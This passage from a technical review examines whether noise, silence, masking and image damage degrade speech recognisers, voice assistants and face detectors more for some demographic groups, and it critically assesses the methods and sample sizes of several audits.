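In an example from the paper, native speakers of two languages read English texts of about the same length. The transcripts from two recognisers differ by an average of 2 words for the first group and 4 for the second. After the auditor adds noise, they differ by 4 and 25 words, so the disagreement has grown by 2 words for the first group and 21 for the second. If the transcripts are 100 words long, the growth per word is 0.02 and 0.21. The difference of 0.19 exceeds the highest threshold that Rajan and colleagues used, 0.15.

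This corresponds to the second criterion of Definition 6, with disagreement in place of error. Since the method measures only how much disagreement grows, Rajan and colleagues argue that it works even when the groups read different texts. That is true only if noise damages both texts similarly. Noise may do more damage to rare words or short, unstressed words, and then a difference in vocabulary would look like a difference between groups.

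### What AequeVox found in 2021

Rajan and colleagues tested the 2021 versions of commercial speech recognisers from Google, IBM and Microsoft, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They compared the recognisers in pairs under eight kinds of perturbation, including added noise, quieter or slower speech, short dropouts, filters that removed high or low frequencies, and clipping, which cuts off the peaks of the sound wave.

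The recordings came from four collections: speech by people with seven native languages, emotional speech by male and female speakers, British English from the Midlands, and Nigerian English. The table shows how often the program flagged a violation against each group at the lowest and highest of four thresholds, and in total across all four.

| Group | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.15 | All four thresholds |
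|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 | 3 | 28 |
| Women | 92 | 10 | 176 |
| UK Midlands English | 36 | 14 | 93 |
| Nigerian English | 75 | 44 | 239 |
| Native English speakers | 168 | 26 | 312 |
| Non-native speakers (average of six groups) | 319 | 51 | 652 |

The last two rows have higher counts because the program compared each of those groups with six others. Rajan and colleagues report from these totals that women's speech generated 528.5% more errors than men's, Nigerian English 156.9% more than Midlands English, and non-native speech 109% more than native speech. These "errors" are flags rather than wrong words, so the first figure doesn't mean that the recognisers got six times as many of women's words wrong. The totals also count a large gap up to four times, once for each threshold it exceeds.

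Which group was harmed more also depended on the perturbation. Slowing the speech produced 18 flags against men and 2 against women, the reverse of the overall pattern. Clipping produced 50 flags against Midlands speakers and 3 against Nigerian speakers. A single total hides these reversals, as an average error rate can.

The samples were tiny, averaging four speakers per group across the comparisons. The collection with seven native languages contributed 28 recordings, each by a different speaker, and the emotional speech came from 32 three-second clips by eight people. The Midlands and Nigerian collections contributed four clips each. Herron and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in WER takes about 35 speakers per group, given typical variation between speakers. More clips or perturbations of the same four voices can't make up for having so few speakers, because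 the result still depends on who those four people are. The findings are best read as a demonstration of the method and are weak evidence about women or Nigerian speakers in general.

Rajan and colleagues also used the program to find fragile words, by counting how often each word appears in one recogniser's transcripts before and after the perturbation. If "brother" appears 16 times in the original transcripts and once in the noisy ones, the recogniser probably misses that word in noise. To check this, they had a speech synthesiser read new sentences containing the words, and added strong noise. Across the three recognisers, the words that the program had marked as fragile produced 68 errors, compared with 21 for those marked as robust.

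### When two recognisers make the same mistake

The main weakness of AequeVox is that two recognisers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose two groups read a 100-word passage, and both recognisers transcribe it perfectly in quiet. In noise, each recogniser gets a different 10 of group A's words wrong, so the transcripts differ in 20 places. For group B, each gets 30 words wrong, but they make the same mistakes on 25 of them, so the transcripts differ in only 10 places. Disagreement has grown by 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B, so with a threshold of 0.05 the program flags a violation against group A, even though group B's true error rate is three times as high.

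The number of differences between two transcripts is never more than the sum of their errors. If two transcripts differ by 25 words, at least one of them must contain 13 or more errors. Any disagreement therefore proves that there are errors, though two transcripts that agree can both be wrong. Growth in disagreement is weaker evidence than disagreement itself, because it also depends on how much the transcripts disagreed in quiet. If both recognisers made the same mistakes in quiet, noise could make their mistakes differ without adding any.

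Shared errors are a realistic worry. A word that both recognisers miss adds nothing to their disagreement, and in noise so loud that both return an empty transcript, they agree perfectly. Herron and colleagues report that most studies find different recognisers biased against the same groups. This doesn't show that the recognisers make the same mistakes on the same words, but it makes assuming independent errors risky, especially for an accent that is rare in all their training data.

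The 2021 study's results depended on which recognisers it paired. With Microsoft and IBM, the program flagged 36 violations for native English speakers and 369 for native speakers of Ganda, a Ugandan language. With Microsoft and Google, it flagged 145 and 150. An auditor who had used only the second pair would have found almost no difference between these two groups. A flag also can't show which recogniser got worse, so it does little to help a customer choose between them.

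An auditor can check the method by having people transcribe a sample from each group, then comparing the growth in disagreement with the growth in true errors. If the two rank the groups differently, the flags are unreliable. The check takes little work for scripted speech, because the script is the correct transcript. Shah and colleagues and Ginjala and colleagues avoid the problem by using collections that already have transcripts. Some audits of face detection take a related shortcut by treating the model's output on the clean image as correct.

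### Choosing the perturbations and their severity

Each of these measures describes only the perturbations tested, and even "noise" varies between studies. Studies usually give the strength of noise as the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two have equal power. Shah and colleagues tested noise at 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, and Ginjala and colleagues at 20, 10 and 0 dB. Rajan and colleagues' AequeVox tests went from 10 to 2 dB, so their mildest noise was as strong as the second-harshest level in Shah and colleagues' tests.

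This matters because a gap often grows and then shrinks as a condition gets worse. Suppose two groups have equal error rates in quiet, and the following rates in noise:

| | Mild noise | Moderate noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8% | 20% | 60% |
| Group B | 14% | 35% | 62% |
| Absolute gap | 6 points | 15 points | 2 points |

An auditor who tested only severe noise would find almost no disparity, and one who averaged over the three levels would find a gap of about 8 points. Both would miss that the recogniser works tolerably for group A and poorly for group B in moderate noise, which may be the most common level in practice. Publishing each group's error rate at every level would show this difference.

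Shah and colleagues adjust for severity when they average over many perturbations. They divide the degradation by an estimate of how much each perturbation damages the sound, so errors in easy conditions count for more. The estimate is the average of two automatic measures, DNSMOS and PESQ, which predict how people would rate a recording's quality. On a scale where the average is 50 and higher means worse, slightly slowed speech scores 19 on DNSMOS but 86 on PESQ. PESQ also rates random noise at 0 dB as less damaging than the same noise at 10 dB, which can't be right. Dividing two groups' degradation by the same number doesn't change the ratio between them, but it does change how much each condition counts in an overall average, so the choice of quality measure can change the overall conclusion.

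A perturbation is a fair test only if the right answer is still recoverable. If people can't make out the words either, a high error rate reflects the recording more than the recogniser. Rajan and colleagues asked 200 online participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how comprehensible the perturbed speech was compared with the original. The average rating was at least 6.78 for every setting and above 7 for 82.9% of them, so they concluded that people could understand the speech at every setting. They still left the two most extreme slow-downs out of the fairness test, because the recognisers' average error rate on them was 0.89.

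The ratings are a weak test of understanding because participants judged how comprehensible the speech seemed instead of writing down what they heard. They could also play the original for comparison, which makes the words easier to recognise. The average loss of comprehensibility was 24% for the mildest settings and 29% for the harshest. This difference is surprisingly small, which suggests the ratings were not very sensitive.

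When Rajan and colleagues kept only the settings with a rating of at least 7.2, women still had more flags than men, and Nigerian speakers still had more than Midlands speakers. The result for non-native speakers was less consistent. Native speakers of English had 246 flags, more than native speakers of French (240), Indonesian (225) or Gujarati (166), but fewer than native speakers of Korean (687).

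The more serious limitation for a fairness audit is that every participant heard the same woman, a native English speaker. Rajan and colleagues assumed that a perturbation affects comprehension equally whoever is speaking. But the audit tests whether perturbations affect some voices more than others, and they may do so for human listeners too. If listeners understand both groups equally well in noise and the recogniser doesn't, the developer has clear evidence that the recogniser could do better. If listeners also struggle more with one group, part of the gap may come from how noise masks those voices, or from the listeners' unfamiliarity with the accent. Separating these explanations would require listeners from each group to transcribe perturbed speech from both groups.

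Applying the same perturbation to everyone also doesn't guarantee the same listening conditions. Herron and colleagues point out that some groups' recordings may already contain more background noise, such as those of speakers of low socioeconomic status in the Fair-Speech dataset. Adding noise to these recordings makes the test harder than the stated noise level suggests. Fixing the signal-to-noise ratio can also make the test too easy for some people, because the program adds less noise to a quiet voice than to a loud one, while real traffic is equally loud for both. If one group tends to speak more softly, an audit at a fixed ratio will underestimate the gap its members experience on a real street.

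## Speech recognition under noise, silence and lost audio

Crowd-sourced recordings mix cheap microphones, background noise and unfamiliar pronunciations, so a high error rate doesn't show which of these caused the errors. To separate these causes, Shah and colleagues built Speech Robust Bench largely from professional recordings of audiobooks and TED talks, which they perturbed in one way at a time. The perturbations included recorded environmental noise, simulated echoes and room acoustics, changes in speed and pitch, frequency filtering and adversarial attacks. For conditions that are hard to simulate, they used real recordings, including dinner parties, meetings and accented speech that had passed an automatic sound-quality check.

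The models ranked differently for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Nvidia's Canary led a public leaderboard of speech recognisers at the time but came fifth for average robustness in English. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, tenth on the leaderboard, came first.

### Gaps between languages and genders

Shah and colleagues compared four multilingual recognisers in English and Spanish and concluded that they were generally more robust in English. On the severity-adjusted scale, Whisper large-v2's degradation averages 5.9 in English and 11.9 in Spanish over the seven kinds of test available in both languages. Accented speech, however, degraded Whisper's results more in English (11.2) than in Spanish (6.8). Canary did far worse on accented Spanish, where its WER rose by 205 percentage points, or about two extra errors for every word spoken. In some other categories, Canary and Meta's MMS degraded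 about equally in both languages. The Spanish and English tests use different speakers and texts, which may explain part of the difference.

The paper's results on gender vary by dataset and only partly support its summary, which states that most models are less robust for women than for men. On average, the models had higher error rates for women on LibriSpeech and on the Spanish audiobooks, where the gap was widest, but higher error rates for men on TED talks, on Common Voice and in recorded meetings.

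The log ratio used for these gender results compares error rates under a perturbation, so it may partly reflect gaps that already existed in clean audio. The clearest sign of unequal degradation was that adversarial attacks on LibriSpeech recordings raised Whisper large-v2's WER significantly more for women than for men. Shah and colleagues found this odd because the attacks don't target any particular frequency range.

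### Nine recognisers under twelve perturbations

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether poor sound could do more harm to people whose speech differs from standard written English. When the sound is unclear, modern recognisers rely on what they have learned about which words usually follow one another, and they may have learned this mainly from standard written English.

The nine models rely to different degrees on knowledge of which wording is likely. Wav2Vec2-large converts short slices of sound directly into letters and has no language model. Three sizes of Whisper (small, medium and large-v3) have a decoder that writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the text so far. The decoder learned which wording is likely from the transcripts of 680,000 hours of audio. The other five models (two sizes of Qwen3-ASR, two of Granite-Speech, and Canary-Qwen-2.5B) pass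 the sound to a large language model that had already been trained on text alone.

The test data came from Common Voice, with about 16,400 recordings and self-reported accents, and Fair-Speech, with self-reported ethnicity. Ginjala and colleagues applied four perturbations at three levels each:

| Perturbation | What it does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Mixes in recorded noise | 20, 10 and 0 dB |
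| Reverberation | Adds the echo of a room | Echo times of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds |
| Silence | Inserts a pause at a random point | 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording's length |
| Masking | Blanks out several chunks of the audio | 10%, 20% and 30% of the recording |

Testing nine models under 12 conditions on two datasets took 216 runs. Masking makes some errors unavoidable because it destroys speech, whereas inserting a pause removes none, and a person could still transcribe almost every word.

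Reverberation did the least damage to the models with some language knowledge. The longest echo raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER on Fair-Speech from 4.7% to 5.0%, and Whisper-large-v3's from 7.8% to 8.4%. The loudest noise raised them to 7.4% and 12.1%.

### Masking narrows the ratio between groups

Masking 30% of the audio narrowed the WER ratio between ethnic groups for all nine models, with amplification ratios from 0.36 to 0.79. Low-accuracy parity explains much of this, because losing words raises every group's error rate by a similar amount. If Qwen3-ASR-1.7B lost 30% of the words and transcribed the rest as well as before, its WER would be 30% + 0.7 × 4.7% = 33.3%, close to the measured 33.9%. By the same calculation, the max/min ratio between its worst-served and best-served ethnic groups would fall from 3.03 to 1.12.

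For Whisper-small, the sum predicts a WER of about 38%, but Ginjala and colleagues measured 57.8%. The recogniser inserted 51,797 words into its transcripts, which probably explains much of the excess.

The other perturbations had mixed effects on the ratio of error rates between ethnic groups. The loudest noise lowered it for most models but raised it by 12% for Granite-Speech-8B, and the longest echo raised it by 9% to 13% for four models. Ginjala and colleagues published these ratios but not the error rates for each group, so the absolute gaps are unknown.

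### Accent gaps in noise and silence

The largest increases in disparity were between accents. One was the increase described earlier for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B in 10 dB noise, even though this model had the lowest max/min ratio of the nine on clean audio. Whisper-small's ratio rose much more, from 3.23 to 15.0, with a 25% pause. The table shows which accents gave the maximum and minimum for each ratio, with the number of recordings in brackets. The last column recalculates the ratio for the three accents with the most recordings: US (1,193), Indian (511) and England (381).

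| Model and condition | Highest WER | Lowest WER | Max/min ratio | Ratio, three largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, clean | African, 8.0% (51) | Australian, 4.4% (98) | 1.82 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 10 dB noise | African, 11.5% (51) | Canadian, 3.9% (99) | 2.96 | 1.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3, clean | Indian, 19.2% (511) | Canadian, 3.6% (99) | 5.38 | 2.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3, 75% silence | England, 30.4% (381) | Canadian, 4.1% (99) | 7.45 | 2.7 |
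| Whisper-small, clean | African, 20.3% (51) | Canadian, 6.3% (99) | 3.23 | 1.5 |
| Whisper-small, 25% silence | African, about 85% (51) | Canadian, about 6% (99) | 15.0 | Not published |

Every ratio depends on at least one small group. Among only the three largest groups, the amplification ratio for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B in noise is about 1.1 instead of 1.63. Noise still raised the error rate most for Indian-accented speech, by 3.5 points, compared with 1.6 for US speakers and 1.3 for speakers from England. So this model, which had the most even error rates across groups on clean audio, did become less even in noise, but by much less than the ratio of 1.63 suggests.

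The Whisper-small result is the most striking and the least reliable. Recordings in this dataset average about ten words, so the 51 recordings of African accents contain roughly 510. A rise from 20% to 85% amounts to about 330 extra errors. Ginjala and colleagues capped Whisper's output at 440 tokens (words or pieces of words) per recording, so a single transcript that repeated itself up to the limit could account for the whole rise. They don't publish the accent figures for this run, so this possibility remains open. At 50% and 75% silence, the amplification ratio fell to about 1.1. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that a shorter pause triggers the problem and a longer one doesn't, but one or two recordings that happened to trigger repetition would produce the same pattern.

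With Whisper-large-v3, a long pause changed which group had the highest WER. WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England. Almost all of that rise came from inserted words, which went from 0.8% to 22.1% of the number spoken. That is about 800 words, which could have come from two or three runaway transcripts. The WER ratio among the three largest groups hardly moved, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio would miss that the worst-affected group had changed.

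### Repetition loops and invented text

Whisper's decoder writes each word based partly on the words before it. When the audio carries little information, the most likely continuation of a phrase can be the same phrase again, so the transcript repeats itself. In one example from Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed a sentence about a police officer as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over. The decoder can also produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. For example, it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

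The same thing happens when there is no speech at all. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, to Whisper-large-v3. The model wrote words for 62% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for every one. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) traced the repetition loops inside the model using 102 recordings that tend to cause them. Intervening on a single attention head, a small component that selects which parts of the input to use, reduced repetition by 78%.

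Under 30% masking, loops made up 86% of Whisper-small's inserted words on Fair-Speech. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted only 1,353 words, of which 3% were repetitions. Wav2Vec2-large, which has no decoder of this kind, almost never repeated itself. The Wav2Vec2-large result supports the view that the decoder causes the loops, but the Qwen3-ASR-1.7B result shows that a recogniser can use a language model without producing many of them.

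Ginjala and colleagues argue that Whisper-large-v3 hallucinates selectively on Indian accents. Even in clean audio, it inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken with an Indian accent, compared with 1.0 for US speakers. Whisper-medium inserted 1.5 per 100 on the same Indian-accented recordings. Without the insertions, the large model would have been more accurate than Whisper-medium on these recordings. But the 95% confidence interval for the large model's word error rate on Indian accents runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, compared with 11.8% to 14.6% for Whisper-medium. An interval that wide suggests that a few looping transcripts dominate the result, so the evidence that such loops are more common with Indian accents is weak.

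The ethnicity data are steadier. On Fair-Speech, Whisper-small inserted 3.4 words per 100 for Black speakers and 0.8 for white speakers, and both larger versions also inserted more for Black speakers. The two Granite models inserted more for white speakers, with the larger one inserting 3.9 words per 100 for white speakers and 2.6 for Black speakers. Which group gets more unwanted insertions therefore depends on the model.

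In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. According to Zolkepli's summary, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence. Speakers with longer pauses had more inventions in their transcripts. These pauses are the natural counterpart of silence inserted into a recording, and they affect an identifiable group of people.

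How the developer runs Whisper also matters. Its original software includes several safeguards, such as thresholds for detecting silence and repetitive text. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, doesn't offer them. Ginjala and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so Whisper couldn't retry a suspicious transcript with some randomness, as it usually does. Their results may overstate the problem for people who use the original software. An audit of that software may understate it for customers of a company that runs Whisper with another program.

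An auditor who counts only invented words can miss a model's failure to transcribe real speech. One version of Whisper, trained to output nothing when there is no speech, produced words for only 17% of Zolkepli's room-tone clips, but it left out all the speech in 58% of clips that contained repeated words.

### Whether audio compression causes the gaps

Ginjala and colleagues attribute many of these differences to how much each recogniser compresses the audio before passing it to the language model. Qwen3-ASR compresses it little, Canary-Qwen moderately and Granite-Speech heavily. Heavy compression may discard fine details of pronunciation, leaving the language model to guess more.

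Masking provides the best evidence for this. With 30% of the audio masked, repetitions made up 3% of inserted words for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 30% for Canary-Qwen and roughly half for the two Granite models. Overall WER on Fair-Speech also followed the order of compression, from 33.9% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B to 35.8% for Canary-Qwen and 43.4% for the smaller Granite.

The case that compression causes accent gaps is weaker. On clean audio, the max/min ratios are 1.82, 2.00 and 3.30, in the order the explanation predicts, but the lowest error rates come from the Australian and Canadian groups, which have fewer than 100 recordings each. Among the three largest groups, the pattern disappears, with ratios of 1.35 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 1.23 for Canary-Qwen and 1.24 for Granite-Speech-2B. For ethnicity, the pattern reverses, with a lower ratio for the smaller Granite (2.53) than for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (3.03). Compression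 can't explain Whisper's loops either, because Whisper doesn't compress audio this way.

The comparison covers only three model families, which differ in training data and other components as well as in compression. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of design from that of training data. A firmer test would be to train one recogniser several times on the same data, changing only the compression.

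### Matched voices and overlapping information

Shamsaie and Modarressi looked for a cause one step earlier, in how a model represents speech. A model turns each recording into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to changes in the sentence's meaning and others to changes in the voice. If the two sets of directions overlap, a later component that extracts the meaning will also pick up some of the voice.

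To measure the overlap, they used the synthetic recordings described earlier. They found the eight directions that best separate the texts and the eight that best separate the voices, then calculated an overlap score Λ, which is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. They prove that, for a simple readout (a weighted sum of the numbers):

average squared disparity ≥ ρ²δ²Λ/m

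The disparity is the difference between two groups' average outputs, δ is the distance between the groups in the space, m is the number of directions (eight), and ρ² is the share of the readout that lies in the meaning directions. If δ and ρ are both 1 and Λ is 0.56, the highest value among the ten models tested, the typical disparity is at least √(0.56/8) = 0.26. If Λ is 0.08, the minimum falls to 0.10. The minimum reaches zero only when there is no overlap.

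Demographic information left in a model does not necessarily make it unfair. The result concerns overlap, and a model can hold plenty of information about the voice as long as it keeps that information apart from the meaning. Shamsaie and Modarressi demonstrated this by adding a small component to WavLM to separate the two. The overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.08 and the accent gap in how clearly the model represents meaning fell from 0.041 to 0.019, while information about the voice increased slightly. On real accented speech, the gap in WER between the best-served and worst-served accents fell from 12.6 to 8.6 points, and every accent improved. Part of the benefit came from training on equal amounts of data for each voice. Without that step, the overlap stayed low but much of the reduction in the gap was lost.

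The proof assumes that meaning, voice and style add together in the model's representation. Its result describes an average over many possible readouts, so a particular readout could still treat two groups equally. Across the ten models, the overlap score correlated closely with measured disparity (0.93), but both numbers come from the same representations. The correlation is therefore better evidence for the proof's assumptions than for users getting worse transcripts.

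### Voice assistants and speech-to-speech models

Outsiders can't inspect the internal representations of commercial voice assistants, so Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two by comparing each one's answers to matched pairs of recordings. The recordings in a pair had the same text and speaking style, but the voices differed in one attribute, such as accent. A program measured how much the two answers differed in wording and tone of voice.

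Answers can also vary when the voice and text stay the same, because the synthesiser and the assistant both have some randomness. To correct for this, the researchers had the synthesiser produce the same sentence in the same voice twice, measured how much the answers differed, and subtracted this "noise floor", which is unrelated to background noise. Suppose the average difference is 0.15 when the voice changes, 0.35 when the text changes and 0.10 when neither does. The effect of the voice relative to the text is then (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.35 − 0.10) = 0.2. The measured values were 0.23 for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and 0.19 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. An assistant that changes its tone to suit the caller would also score above zero, so this figure alone doesn't establish harm.

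Accuracy is easier to interpret. When asked questions about what they had heard, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones, while Google's Gemini answered 94.6% and 89.8% correctly. Both assistants made about 1.9 times as many errors for the Mandarin accent. The voices came from a Google synthesiser, but OpenAI's model showed a similar gap, so the gap is unlikely to come only from Google's model hearing Google's own voices. However, if the synthesiser renders Mandarin accents badly, both assistants would make more errors on them. In a check against 60 hours of real conversation, the gaps measured with synthetic voices predicted the real ones fairly well (rank correlation 0.86), but the check covered open models and not these two assistants.

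These recordings had no background noise. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested noise and accents separately on assistants that handle customer-service calls. The table shows the share of 114 retail tasks, such as returning an item, that each assistant completed.

| Assistant | American accents, no noise | With noise | With diverse accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% |
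| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% |

Accents barely affected Google's assistant but reduced xAI's successes by more than a third. Many failures began when the assistant misheard a name or email address, even when it was spelled out letter by letter, and so couldn't verify the customer. One wrong letter hardly changes the word error rate but can end the call. With 114 tasks, differences of a few points may be due to chance, and Ray and colleagues call the accent results only indicative because the voices were synthetic.

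Their design can't show whether noise harms callers with some accents more than others. They tested noise with American voices and other accents on quiet calls, and the only condition that combined noise with those accents also added interruptions. Every call, including the quiet ones, passed through simulated telephone compression. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of compression degrades women's speech more than men's, so any such gap would already be present in the baseline.

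*You Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, 2026) tested accents both in quiet and in noise. With audio alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 7.2% of words wrong for Indian accents and 6.7% for US accents. Adding babble from other voices at 5 dB raised these to 43% and 27%. This gap of 16 points could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 14 points and there were only 50 recordings per accent, with different texts. The results therefore don't establish that the model is fair in quiet but unfair in noise.

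Their main experiment is more reliable because it paired the same 150 recordings with 500 faces, using software to match the lips to the speech, so any difference in the transcripts had to come from the video. They compared groups of faces by ethnicity, gender and both together, for two models and three accents. The largest gap between groups was statistically significant in four of 18 comparisons in quiet and eight of 18 in noise. More gaps may have been significant in noise because models rely more on the video when the sound is poor. The largest gap in any comparison was about 4 points of WER in both conditions.

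Accurate transcription doesn't guarantee equally good answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two of three speech models transcribed six accents about equally well, with WERs between 5.8% and 9.1%. But *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) reports that a speaker's accent and perceived gender affect how closely a speech model's answers keep to the topic, more so for some models than others. *VIBE* (2026), which used real recordings of second-language speakers, also found that the effect of accent on open-ended answers varied widely between models and tasks. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) found that stereotyped content didn't change the voice in which five models replied, but the test couldn't have found a change because the models' output voices were fixed.

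### Simulated perturbations and real recordings

Almost all these results come from perturbations added in software. *FFASR* (2026) observes that real recordings of distant speech combine overlapping talkers, hesitations and faraway microphones, so they test a recogniser as a whole but can't isolate one cause.

Simulating one condition at a time is unrealistic because real conditions usually occur together. *Mega-ASR* (2026) notes that a classroom or a car can combine background noise, distance, echo, obstructions and distortion from the device. An audit that tests each condition separately will miss cases where two together harm one group more than their separate effects would suggest. Adding noise to a recording of calm speech also doesn't reproduce the way people tend to speak louder and more clearly in noisy places. In *NOPE-HYPE* (2026), models trained with artificial random noise performed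 worse on realistic noise than models trained on recordings of real environments.

An earlier study, *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024), used real noise. The researchers had pairs of people act out scripted conversations between police officers and members of the public, and recorded them with body-worn cameras. They recorded 25 hours from 247 speakers in quiet indoor settings and 68 hours from 246 speakers outdoors in noise. All the speakers were native English speakers who reported their own sex, age group, race and regional accent. The researchers ran the recordings through 12 recognisers from 2021 and 2022, including products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

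Error rates rose outdoors, and they rose more for some groups, notably pairs of teenagers, Southern speakers, Asian speakers and Hispanic speakers. These results directly measure unequal degradation in real noise, but the indoor and outdoor recordings are separate collections, so differences in what people said or how they said it may account for part of the change. Wang and colleagues tested whether models differed significantly in fairness, but not whether noise affected one group significantly more than another. Most of the researchers worked for Axon, which makes the cameras, and the recognisers they tested are now several generations old.

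Real recordings can also hide failures if they have been edited. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips in which Whisper either repeated itself at length or wrote words where there was no speech. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but keeps only the parts where someone is speaking. The rate was 0.01% in a collection of carefully prepared read speech. Auditors who use edited clips will therefore rarely see the pauses and background sounds that trigger invented text.

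Tests with synthetic voices are a further step removed from real use. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) cites a finding that 21% to 34% of the failures that recognisers show on synthetic speech don't occur on human speech. In *SCENEBench* (2026), the ranking of models on synthetic audio largely held on human recordings, although the scores differed. Synthetic tests may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models, but measuring the size of a gap between groups requires real speakers. The most informative audit would record the same people reading the same text in a quiet room and on a noisy street, then add street noise to the quiet recordings in software. If each group's errors rise by similar amounts in both noisy versions, the auditor can use the much cheaper simulation for further tests.

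## Face detection and face recognition in degraded images

A camera system that identifies people works in two steps. Face detection finds the faces in an image, usually by drawing a box around each one. Face recognition then compares a detected face with stored photographs to establish whose it is. The system may compare the face with a single photograph, as when a phone checks for its owner, or with a gallery, as when police look for a suspect.

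A detector can miss a face or draw a box where there is none. A recogniser can match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two images of the same person (a false negative). Errors in the two steps accumulate. Suppose a detector finds 95% of one group's faces in dim light and 85% of another's, and the recogniser correctly matches 90% of the detected faces in both groups. The whole system then identifies 85.5% of the first group and 76.5% of the second, although an audit of the recogniser alone would show equal match rates.

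### A benchmark of six face detectors

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested whether image damage harms detection more for some groups than others. They compared commercial detectors from Amazon, Google and Microsoft with three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. The commercial systems date from 2021, so the results are now a historical baseline.

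The test used 66,662 images from four datasets. Adience and UTKFace contain pictures of single faces, MIAP contains whole scenes, and Casual Conversations contains videos of actors. The researchers took one frame from each video. They damaged every image in 15 ways at five levels of severity, using visual noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as pixelation. Including the originals, this made 5,066,312 images.

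None of the datasets had hand-drawn face boxes, so the researchers treated each detector's output on the clean image as the right answer. They scored its output on the damaged version by average precision, a standard measure that is highest when the new boxes match the original ones. The score is an average over ten levels of required overlap between the boxes, from 50% to 95%.

### What the clean-image comparison misses

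Treating the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer roughly isolates the effect of the damage from the detector's ordinary accuracy. It also hides any disparity that already exists in clean images, because a face that the detector misses both before and after the damage doesn't count as an error.

Suppose a detector finds 98 of 100 faces in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. After blurring, it finds 88 and 74, so it misses 12 people in group A and 26 in group B. The detector misses more people in group B even though group A seems to suffer more from blurring, losing 10.2% of the faces originally found compared with 7.5% in group B.

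Average precision also falls when a box moves slightly, even if the detector still finds the face. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) used a simpler measure in an earlier study, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*. They tested the three commercial detectors on the same images and counted an error whenever the number of detected faces changed. To check this measure, they drew boxes by hand on 772 images and found that the measure correlated closely with precision (0.91). They put the error rate on clean images at well under 1%, which suggests that the detectors missed few faces in those images, though the missed faces could still belong mostly to one group.

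### Which groups the damage affected most

Both studies found that damage generally affected detection more for people who were older, masculine-presenting, darker-skinned or dimly lit. The error rates from the 2021 study show how large the differences were, averaged over all types and levels of damage:

| Comparison | Dataset | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine- and masculine-presenting | Adience | 18.8% | 19.8% |
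| Feminine- and masculine-presenting | Casual Conversations | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Feminine- and masculine-presenting | MIAP | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| Feminine- and masculine-presenting | UTKFace | About 9.0% | About 9.0% |
| Lighter and darker skin | Casual Conversations | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| Bright and dim lighting | Casual Conversations | 7.8% | 12.5% |

The odds of an error (errors divided by correct results) were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest on Adience, and 38% higher on MIAP.

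Apart from lighting, most of these gaps are under 2 percentage points, but some subgroups fared worse. Among men aged 19 to 45, the detectors made 27 errors on those with darker skin for every 20 on those with lighter skin. The averages also combine very different conditions. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, caused Amazon's detector to make errors on 43% of the Casual Conversations images.

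The 2022 benchmark tested more detectors and found disparities in the same directions. Across 24 combinations of six detectors and four datasets, image damage changed the output more for masculine-presenting people in 19 and for feminine-presenting people in four. These results are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be, because all six detectors processed the same four sets of images. The oldest group consistently had the lowest scores. On Casual Conversations, the only dataset with skin types, all six detectors did worse for darker-skinned people. The commercial detectors were no fairer overall than the academic ones.

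The gender result surprised Dooley and colleagues, because earlier audits of facial analysis had found more errors for women. They suggest that longer hair may make a feminine-presenting person's head take up more of the image, but they had no data to test this.

### Skin type and dim light

Part of the skin-type gap in Casual Conversations arises because 36% of the sample's images of darker-skinned people were dimly lit, compared with 21% for lighter-skinned people. The detectors' error rate was 4.7 percentage points higher in dim light, so by Kitagawa's method the difference in lighting accounts for roughly 0.7 points of the 1.2-point gap. However, the sample doesn't represent everyday lighting well, because the researchers capped the number of images per subgroup, which removed more bright images than dim ones.

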